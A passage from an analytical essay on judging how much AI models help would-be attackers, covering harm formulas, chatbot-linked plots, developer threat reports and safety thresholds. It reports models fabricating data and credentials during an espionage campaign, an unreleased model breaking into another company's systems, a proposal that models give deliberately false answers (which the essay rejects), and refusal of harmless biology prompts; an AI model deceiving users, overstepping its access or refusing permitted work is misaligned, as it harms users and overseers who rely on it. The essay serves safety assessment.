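| Worse plans, same number of attempts | 10 | 0.03 | 30 | 19 | 49 |

Worse plans can thus raise total harm if they prompt enough extra attempts. Here, that would take about 14 attempts instead of ten, an increase of 40%.

The result also depends on how harmful a failure is. If Hf were below about 1, the fifteen worse attempts would do less harm than the ten better ones. They would also do less harm if success were catastrophic. With Hs at 10,000, the totals are about 5,020 for the better plans and 4,530 for the worse ones, and failures contribute almost nothing to either. So for weapons meant to kill thousands, total harm depends mainly on whether N rises faster than p falls. Harm from failures matters more for conventional attacks, where a success and a bad accident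 are closer in scale.

Hf is an average, so it doesn't show how much harm varies between failures. If 99 failures in 100 hurt nobody and one does 200 units of harm, Hf is 2. The formula also treats N and p as fixed, although a failure can change both. If ten people start with the better plans and each tries again after half of his failures, they will make about 19 attempts, with a total expected harm of 131. If discouragement and arrests cut retries to a fifth of failures, the ten will make about 12 attempts, with a total expected harm of 85. A person who learns from a failure also has a higher p on the next attempt.

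The next table lists how a fluent but wrong plan could raise or lower each term, and grades the evidence on AI's effect. "Moderate" evidence comes from experiments on harmless or stand-in tasks, "weak" evidence from individual cases or indirect measurements, and "very weak" evidence from opinion or inference.

| Term | Could rise because | Could fall because | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | the plan makes success look likely | people waste time, give up or get caught | weak |
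| p | the rest of the plan is good and the user fixes the error | the error is fatal and the user misses it | moderate |
| Hs | a confident plan encourages bigger ambitions | the user settles for a smaller result | very weak |
| Hf | accidents, partial success, panic | the attempt stalls before anything dangerous exists | weak |

The evidence on p comes mostly from the trials in the previous two sections. The rest of this section is mainly about N and Hf.

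### Confidence and the decision to start

The best data on confidence come from the study of novices by Zhang and colleagues. People with models were more confident than people without them every time the researchers asked. Much of that confidence was justified, because they also gave more right answers. But the researchers report higher confidence across all their task sets. If that includes the long virology project, where models did not improve accuracy, the extra confidence there was unjustified.

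AI raters who did not know which group had written an answer found confidence in the writing about 33 percentage points more often when people had models, and frustration about 39 points more often. Some of the confident tone may come from the models, since participants seem to have pasted in model text. About 83% of participants tried to verify the models' answers, and 52% expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

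This is only indirect evidence about N. The participants were paid to answer questions and did not have to decide whether to risk prison or injury. Confidence in an answer also differs from confidence in a whole project.

The laboratory trial comes a little closer, because participants chose which tasks to attempt. Those with models started more tasks but grew less convinced that the models were helping. Outside a trial, someone could do harm before such doubts set in. Hong and colleagues counted 13 of the 77 people with models and 12 of the 76 without them as having dropped out or attended too few sessions, so there was no sign that models affected who gave up. Hourly pay and a completion bonus probably kept many people from quitting, so the trial can't show how failure affects someone working alone and unpaid.

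A model might also encourage an attempt directly. In December 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys and asked chatbots about violent attacks. According to the Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*, ChatGPT offered help in 61% of cases. The headline quotes the end of an answer about weapons from the Chinese model DeepSeek. These replies are disturbing, but because the boys were invented, the test can't show whether such replies move anyone closer to an attack. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, has questioned the evidence behind a prominent warning that chatbots will radicalize people into terrorism.

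### Plots in which someone consulted a chatbot

Real plots involving generative AI are becoming common. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from the counter-terrorism research centre ICCT, counts at least eleven by terrorists and extremists in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. In one recent case, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and allege that he used AI in the planning.

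A count like this is weak evidence of cause. If a fifth of people use chatbots to plan ordinary things, about a fifth of plotters will probably use them too, even if no chatbot ever changes an outcome. The count also includes only cases that came to light, and a plotter who leaves a long record with a chatbot may be easier to catch. To show that a chatbot mattered, an investigator would need to know what the person had decided before the conversation, whether the answer gave him something he could not easily have found elsewhere, and whether he acted on it.

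Public accounts seldom go that far. A news report republished by the House Homeland Security Committee says that the suspected gunman in a shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed plans for a campus attack with ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general has since expanded an investigation of OpenAI. The allegation does not establish whether he would have attacked anyway. Shooting people takes little technical knowledge, so if the chatbot did contribute, it is at least as plausible that it did so through encouragement as through information.

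Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) reports a November 2026 case in which a police raid on the apartment of a "doomsday prepper" led to the evacuation of 80 properties. He had made an explosive device, and a court heard that AI had encouraged him. The evacuation was a harm that occurred without an attack. The claim about encouragement is harder to assess, because a defendant can benefit from sharing the blame with a chatbot. His conversations with the AI would be better evidence.

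The most detailed account of an armed group using AI is a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University. Ingram's *The handler was the app* reports that Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction in West Africa. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that the groups had specialized units and internal training for AI, and that AI helped them plan attacks. Ingram also describes fighters who took a chatbot's advice on a manoeuvre, practised it until they stopped failing, and then captured a military base.

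Errors in a plan are much less of an obstacle to a group that can rehearse it and see what goes wrong, and in this episode the rehearsal may have contributed more than the advice. Correcting errors through rehearsal is easier with conventional tactics than with weapons whose failures are hard to see or dangerous to repeat. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes Juelich as writing that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

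These accounts are former members' recollections, with no comparison to similar groups that lacked AI. They are good evidence that the groups adopted the tools and were enthusiastic about them, but weaker evidence that attacks became more frequent or deadlier as a result.

Tests by officials have a different limit. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This shows that the models would help, but not whether a novice could carry out their suggestions, or would want to after reading them. In March, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had asked Congress's audit office to examine what is known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to conduct terrorist activities, so the causal question was still officially open.

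### What developers see

Developers can read some conversations that outsiders can't, so their threat reports show more of what happened between request and result. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had Claude do an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 organizations. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained passwords and other credentials that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries.

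Even so, Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The model's errors slowed the attackers, who had to check what it told them, but checking was quick. Trying a password, for example, takes seconds and gives a clear result. In the company's examples, a person spent 2 to 20 minutes reviewing work that had taken the model one to six hours. Errors matter less when an attacker can check results this easily and has many targets, because he can make many attempts and loses little when one fails. Someone working on a physical weapon may need weeks to find out that a step has failed.

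The case also supports the view that persistence gets people caught. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, and then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims, which was itself a burden.

AI's role is clearer here than in the terrorism cases because the model carried out much of the attack. It is less clear how much the group needed the model, since a well-resourced state group could presumably have attacked some of the same organizations with human hackers. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than the one used in this operation and may make fewer such errors.

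Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case outside cyberspace, in which a group in Yemen used Claude to develop software for conventional weapons. The group ran a field test, which apparently failed. Within hours, its members were using Claude to learn why. Anthropic found no evidence that they had fielded a working weapon, and it banned their accounts, but they had already built some tools that did not depend on Claude.

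This is a single case, and the people involved already had expertise and hardware. The report also does not establish whether the model's work or something else caused the failure. It is still the most direct published example of people who failed at a weapon test and immediately returned to a chatbot.

The same report's five biology cases attracted far more attention. They involved working scientists, whom Anthropic does not accuse of intending harm. In one case, Anthropic judged that its weakest models had given the researcher mostly clerical help. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who says it is impossible to determine how, if at all, the work related to a state weapons programme. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, was more alarmed and called the cases "chilling", according to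 The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

Koblentz's reading seems safer here. The cases show demand for models in sensitive research, but not an attempted attack, successful or failed, so we can't use them to set a value for any term in the formula. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it does not take the cases as evidence of imminent biological threats uplifted by Claude. The article also cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The survey reports informed opinion, and most of the other available evidence is also opinion.

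In one of the biology cases, Anthropic banned the accounts of a service that gave researchers unauthorized access, but its operator was back within days. Detection lowers N only if it leads to something with a more lasting effect than a ban.

Threat reports give a skewed picture of misuse. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can't tell from those cases how often misuse happens or fails. Someone who followed a bad plan for a month and then gave up would be unlikely to appear in any threat report.

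### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that tried to develop biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s, is a well-studied example of a group that failed repeatedly and then killed people. It had money, trained scientists and its own buildings. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned former members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011), which describes years of technical failure.

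The group's biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Its early chemical attacks also failed, and one badly injured a member of the group. But its June 1994 chemical attack in Matsumoto killed eight people, one of whom died years later. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13.

After failing in one field, the leaders put more effort into another, where they made more progress. An assessor who had correctly judged the biological programme incompetent could still have badly misjudged the group. The group's chance of success also changed from one attempt to the next, whereas the simple formula assumes it stays fixed.

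The failures produced plenty of warnings. Neighbours complained of foul smells from the group's buildings, and people fell ill, but the authorities were slow to act, partly because the movement had legal protection as a religion. When police prepared large raids in 1995, the group attacked the subway in a hurry, apparently hoping to disrupt the raids. The danger of discovery brought the attack forward, but the haste probably also made it less deadly than the group had intended.

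The harm from the subway attack also spread beyond those directly hurt. Amy Smithson and Leslie-Anne Levy report in *Ataxia* (2000) that about 5,500 people sought medical care afterward. Most had little or no sign of poisoning, but hospitals still had to examine them. A failed attack that the public took seriously could put some of the same pressure on hospitals.

Aum is famous because it eventually succeeded. Groups that failed twice and gave up left little for historians to study, so the case shows that a group can persist through failure, but not how often groups do. Aum was also exceptionally rich and well staffed, so few of the novices that assessors worry about could have absorbed as many setbacks. One could argue that the biological programme reduced total harm, since it tied up skilled people and money for years. That depends on what the group would have done with them instead, which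 nobody can know.

### Answering dangerous requests with deliberate errors

If wrong plans waste attackers' time, developers could supply them on purpose, as Zhang and colleagues suggest in the discussion of their study. They argue that a refusal is easy to recognize as a safeguard and may lead a determined person to look elsewhere, while a plausible but wrong answer keeps that person busy with something that can't work. Scale AI, the company that led the study, repeats the suggestion in its summary.

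The case for deterring attackers with false answers is reasonable. A refusal delays an attacker by only a few seconds and shows him which request was blocked. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, the operator responded to refusals by sending the requests to another company's model. A false answer wouldn't show an attacker that he had been blocked, and he could lose money and months acting on it, with more chances of being detected. If attackers knew that models sometimes deliberately gave false answers about weapons, they would have to check even the true ones. Computer security already relies on a similar idea, the honeypot, a fake system that attracts intruders and wastes their time.

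It is unclear whether deliberately giving wrong answers would work. Zhang and colleagues present the advantage over refusals as something they observed, but their study did not deliberately give anyone wrong answers, so it could not measure the difference.

Under the formula, deliberate errors can lead to either less or more expected harm than a refusal. Suppose ten people ask a model for help with an attack. After a refusal, four give up and six find similar help elsewhere, each with a 5% chance of success. Using the earlier values for harm, the expected total harm is 41. If the model instead gives deliberately wrong answers that keep all ten trying but cut each person's chance of success to 1%, the total is 30. But if the errors also make failures twice as harmful, raising Hf from 2 to 4, the total is 50. Deliberate errors therefore reduce expected harm only if the reduction in p outweighs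 any increase in N and Hf.

The risk of accidents is a serious objection to deliberately giving false instructions. A person who follows them in a hazardous field may hurt himself, a flatmate or the firefighters who come to help. To prevent this, a developer would need errors that reliably stop a project without making it more dangerous, however someone acts on them, and nobody could test that on real weapons. A refusal avoids this risk because it gives the person no instructions to follow.

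The policy would also harm legitimate users. If one flagged request in 1,000 came from an attacker, the policy would mislead 999 other people, such as students and vaccine researchers, for every attacker. A scientist who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a false answer may base an experiment or a patient's treatment on it. Current safeguards are also imprecise. In SecureBio's tracking, described earlier, one Anthropic model still left about 43% of harmless biology prompts unanswered in November 2026, and under this policy many of those might have received false answers instead.

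People can rely on a model's answers only if they believe it is trying to tell the truth. A published policy of lying in some fields would give them reason to doubt its answers in others, and an unpublished policy would be worse once people found out. Training a model to lie in some fields might also make it dishonest in others. Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user made it deceptive on unrelated subjects as well. This did not happen when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, so a carefully framed policy might avoid the problem, but a developer would have to show that it did.

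Deliberate errors would also make misuse risk harder to assess. If a model scored low on a dangerous subject, outside testers couldn't easily tell whether it lacked the knowledge or was giving wrong answers on purpose. If a reworded question then produced a correct answer, the model would turn out to be capable in a subject where it had seemed weak.

Novices are the most likely to be fooled, but they were already the least likely to succeed. Experts would catch more of the errors, and anyone can compare several models, as about half of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues evidently did. The benefit would therefore be smallest against the most capable attackers.

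On present evidence, the objections outweigh the case for deterrence. A model can decline openly while the developer investigates the account, which keeps some of the benefit of detection without misleading anyone. Researchers could test the deterrent effect on a harmless project, such as repairing a bicycle. They could randomly assign people to receive refusals, deliberate errors or ordinary help, then measure how long each group kept trying, how many noticed the errors and how many finished anyway.

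## Reaching a risk judgement and deciding when to repeat it

The evidence on a leading model in late 2026 is usually mixed. The model outscores experts on biology benchmarks, but people who use it still write plans with fatal errors, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of it. Even so, the developer has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests on each new frontier model and decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A group of company leaders reviews the results. They can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as expert questioning or a laboratory trial.

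Automated tests are better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that a high score doesn't establish that a model has reached a threshold. Now that leading models pass most biology tests, those tests rule out very little, and the risk judgement depends on evidence that is slower to gather and more subjective.

### What the thresholds require

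Developers define their thresholds differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel weapons (CB-2). OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single first level covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

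| Threshold | Whose uplift counts | What the model helps them do | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | make or obtain known weapons, and use them | none given |
| Anthropic CB-2 | a well-funded team with recent PhDs | develop and use a novel weapon without a world-leading specialist | for example, the best AI models of 2023 |
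| OpenAI High | people with a basic relevant technical background | create known threats | tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | experts, or nobody if the model works alone | develop a novel threat, or complete the whole process without people | none given |
| Google DeepMind, first level | people or groups with low to medium resources | cause additional severe harm in set scenarios | none given |

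The definitions affect which studies are relevant. The novices who answered written questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues had no science background, so they had less training than the people described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions. The undergraduates in Active Site's laboratory trial are a closer match. That trial also kept AI summaries out of the internet group's search results, so its baseline was closer to the tools of 2021 than an ordinary search engine is today.

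None of the definitions specifies whether one weak step keeps a model below the threshold, but their wording gives some guidance. CB-2 covers the whole path from design to use, so a model falls short if it fails at a stage where the team would still need a rare specialist, but not if it is weak only at stages the team can handle itself. Under the part of OpenAI's Critical level that concerns a model working alone, failure at any required step keeps the model below the threshold, because no person is there to fix it.

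The thresholds for known weapons are vaguer. They require "significant" or "meaningful" help, which a model could provide while being poor at one step. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, objects that the High level doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The share matters because a model's weakness at one step usually lowers the number of people who succeed without reducing it to zero. If a million people have the relevant background, 0.01% is 100 people. Until a developer chooses a share, nobody can say whether being poor at one step keeps its model below the threshold.

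### One decision under mixed evidence

In November 2026, Anthropic had to make such a decision about Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the relevant parts of the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used the model to write research reports in two scenarios, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5.

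However, no report written with this model or its predecessors had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and treated small variations on existing work as new. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analyzing data but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered. The company decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

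That seems right on this evidence. The time estimates measure how much work the model saved, and a plan that would have taken three weeks to write can still be unworkable. Anthropic had reasoned the same way in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described several weaknesses of an earlier model as "disqualifying" for CB-2 and noted that the new model had not improved on them.

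Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but complains that Anthropic never made clear what result would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. A developer can easily fix the first problem by writing down before the test which result would change its decision, as Anthropic did for critical failures in the Mythos Preview trial. The second is harder to fix because, if poor judgement is the main thing keeping a model below the threshold, one advance in judgement could make all its other strengths usable at once.

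Anthropic's precautions depended only partly on the threshold. In September it had judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, but "with some uncertainty", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and it kept its existing biological safeguards. For Opus 5.5, it described these as "expanded". Its policy for a model that reaches CB-2 is to extend existing protections to more kinds of use, so the company seems to have taken part of that step early. It released 5.2 in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

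### Caution and its costs

OpenAI has gone further and treated a model as having crossed a threshold without proof that it had. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's system card for a 2025 product, states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High anyway. OpenAI has since made this its general practice when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are also rated High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Readers therefore need to know whether a "High" rating means that the developer has shown a danger or that it could not exclude one.

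The first argument for caution is that a developer can loosen an unnecessary safeguard within weeks, while a missing one could allow an epidemic that nobody can undo. Tests also tend to miss abilities that people discover later, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. And safeguards take months to build, as METR points out, so a developer that waits for a trial to show danger will not have them ready in time.

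A cybersecurity incident supports this argument. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. It has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, and this kind of monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

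Much of the burden of caution falls on legitimate researchers, though. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average could hide a much higher rate in one field. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions, the safeguards could interrupt every one of them while the overall rate stayed well below 5%. Verified access helps, but a student or small laboratory may find it harder to qualify than a large institute.

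Suppose safeguards would deprive legitimate users of 1 unit of benefit and prevent 50 units of expected harm if the model is above the threshold. They are worth adding if the chance that it is above the threshold exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. If they would prevent only 5 units, that chance has to exceed 20%. People can accept this reasoning and still disagree about safeguards because they disagree about how much harm the safeguards would prevent. The calculation also favours narrow safeguards, since blocking a small set of the most worrying requests may prevent most of the harm while depriving legitimate users of much less benefit.

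### What forecasters expected of the laboratory trial

Experts can also overestimate what a model will enable people to do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's 2025 trial: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts for how many novices would complete all three core tasks in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

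| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, and much of their error came from overestimating how many unaided novices would succeed. They expected nearly five times the actual number, perhaps because they underestimated how much they had learned from teachers. Superforecasters were nearly right about the unaided success rate but still expected models to double it. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and one trial can't show that skilled forecasters are generally more accurate than experts.

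The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

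There are good reasons why the forecasters' estimates changed so little after such a large surprise. The outbreak question includes laboratory accidents and skilled attackers, and a trial of novices has little bearing on either. The trial also tested models that were already being replaced. The estimates also became more alike, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers, so this agreement isn't evidence of accuracy.

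Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a different trial result would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. An assessor can use answers like these to decide before a trial which results would justify new safeguards. The forecasters expected lower success rates, with a median prediction for the group with models of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These predictions may be too low, because the forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues showed that many of the failures came from wrong choices made on paper, some of which newer models avoid.

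### Why a finding of weakness expires

A finding that a model is weak at something applies only to the version tested, with the tools and users it had at the time. A new model may not make the same mistakes, but the weakness can also disappear without a new model. Search can supply a fact the model never stored, and better software around the model can let it check its work or run specialist programs. Users also get better with practice, and METR notes that outside developers may need months to build the tools that make a model most useful.

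OpenAI's rules for retesting cover every new frontier model, new features, permission for users to train a model further, and minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. The tests also have to be updated as new tools appear. According to Turner, OpenAI's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra included an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone.

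Test results can go out of date even before a model is released. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests on one sensitive benchmark. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Both variants had the same name, so evaluators have to report exactly which configuration they tested.

The threshold can change too. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the May version revised the threshold for novel weapons (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework. A statement that a model is "below the threshold" therefore needs the dates of both the threshold and the test.

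Testing on a fixed schedule can lead to rushed work that underestimates a model's abilities. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. One round finished three days late, and the company extended the interval to six months, partly for this reason. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Combining a schedule with triggers such as a new release is sensible, because the triggers catch sudden changes and the schedule catches gradual ones, such as users gaining skill.

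### Trials every six months

Laboratory trials are too slow for this release cycle. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the release. Participants in Active Site's trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and setting up and running the trial took a team of four more than a year of full-time work. Rodriguez and colleagues published their recount of the failures 15 months after the last session.

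METR proposes running trials alongside the release cycle, perhaps twice a year, with several models in each. Developers would still benchmark each release, and the trials would show whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do with the models. If a trial found more uplift than expected, developers could tighten the safeguards on models already in use. The public would face a higher risk for a few months before then, which METR considers tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

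The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. It adds that benchmarks lose much of their value once models beat them, often within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap. METR sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost.

The proposal is good, but a trial of the same size would often be inconclusive. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as in the 2025 trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Organizers could recruit more people, or they could choose tasks that more novices can finish and let everyone attempt each part separately, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. Without such changes, repeated trials might keep showing no significant difference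 even as uplift grew.

### Models that nobody can recall

METR's plan assumes that a developer can correct a mistake after release. This isn't true of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once people have copies, the developer can't recall them, add safeguards to them or monitor their use. Others can also train the model further and connect it to tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it.

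An assessor of an open-weight model has to judge what it might enable over several years, and a trial is most useful before the release. OpenAI treats releasing a model's weights as a reason for new tests, which may include training the model further, as an attacker might. A developer could also wait to release the weights until a trial shows how a similar closed model performs.

An assessor should measure uplift against older tools as well as current ones. People often argue that a new open model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already public. This is a fair point about a single release, but a series of such releases would run into the "boiling frog" problem described earlier.

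### What a sound report contains

A report on uplift should show what its evidence covers and when that evidence will stop applying. The table adds detail to the invented bicycle trial from the first section.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Model X, version 2.1, at its highest reasoning setting, tested in March |
| Tools and safeguards | web search and photographs; standard safeguards on |
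| Users | 200 adults who had never repaired a wheel, with two hours of training in using the model |
| Baseline | a search engine with AI summaries blocked |
| Results by kind of task | chose the right parts: 80 of 100 with the model, 60 of 100 without; then finished the repair: 30 of those 80, 20 of those 60 |
| Absolute uplift | 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 22) |
| Relative uplift | 1.5 times (0.9 to 2.5) |
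| Known gaps | weak advice on manual work; nobody tested video or experienced mechanics |
| Retest if | a new version, video support or better repair software appears, or 12 months pass |

The breakdown by task shows that the model helped mostly with choosing parts, which the overall result would have hidden. A developer that takes precautions after an inconclusive result like this one should explain in the report that it did so because it could not rule out a danger.

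For a dangerous subject, the public version should describe gaps only in general terms, such as "poor practical judgement". An attacker could use a precise list to work out which answers to distrust and where to seek other help. Outside reviewers still need the details to check whether the gaps are real. Anthropic commits to disclosing where it has removed material from a public risk report and aims to briefly explain why. But it requires a full outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, or when its oversight trust asks for one. A disputed judgement about biology would not trigger a review by itself.
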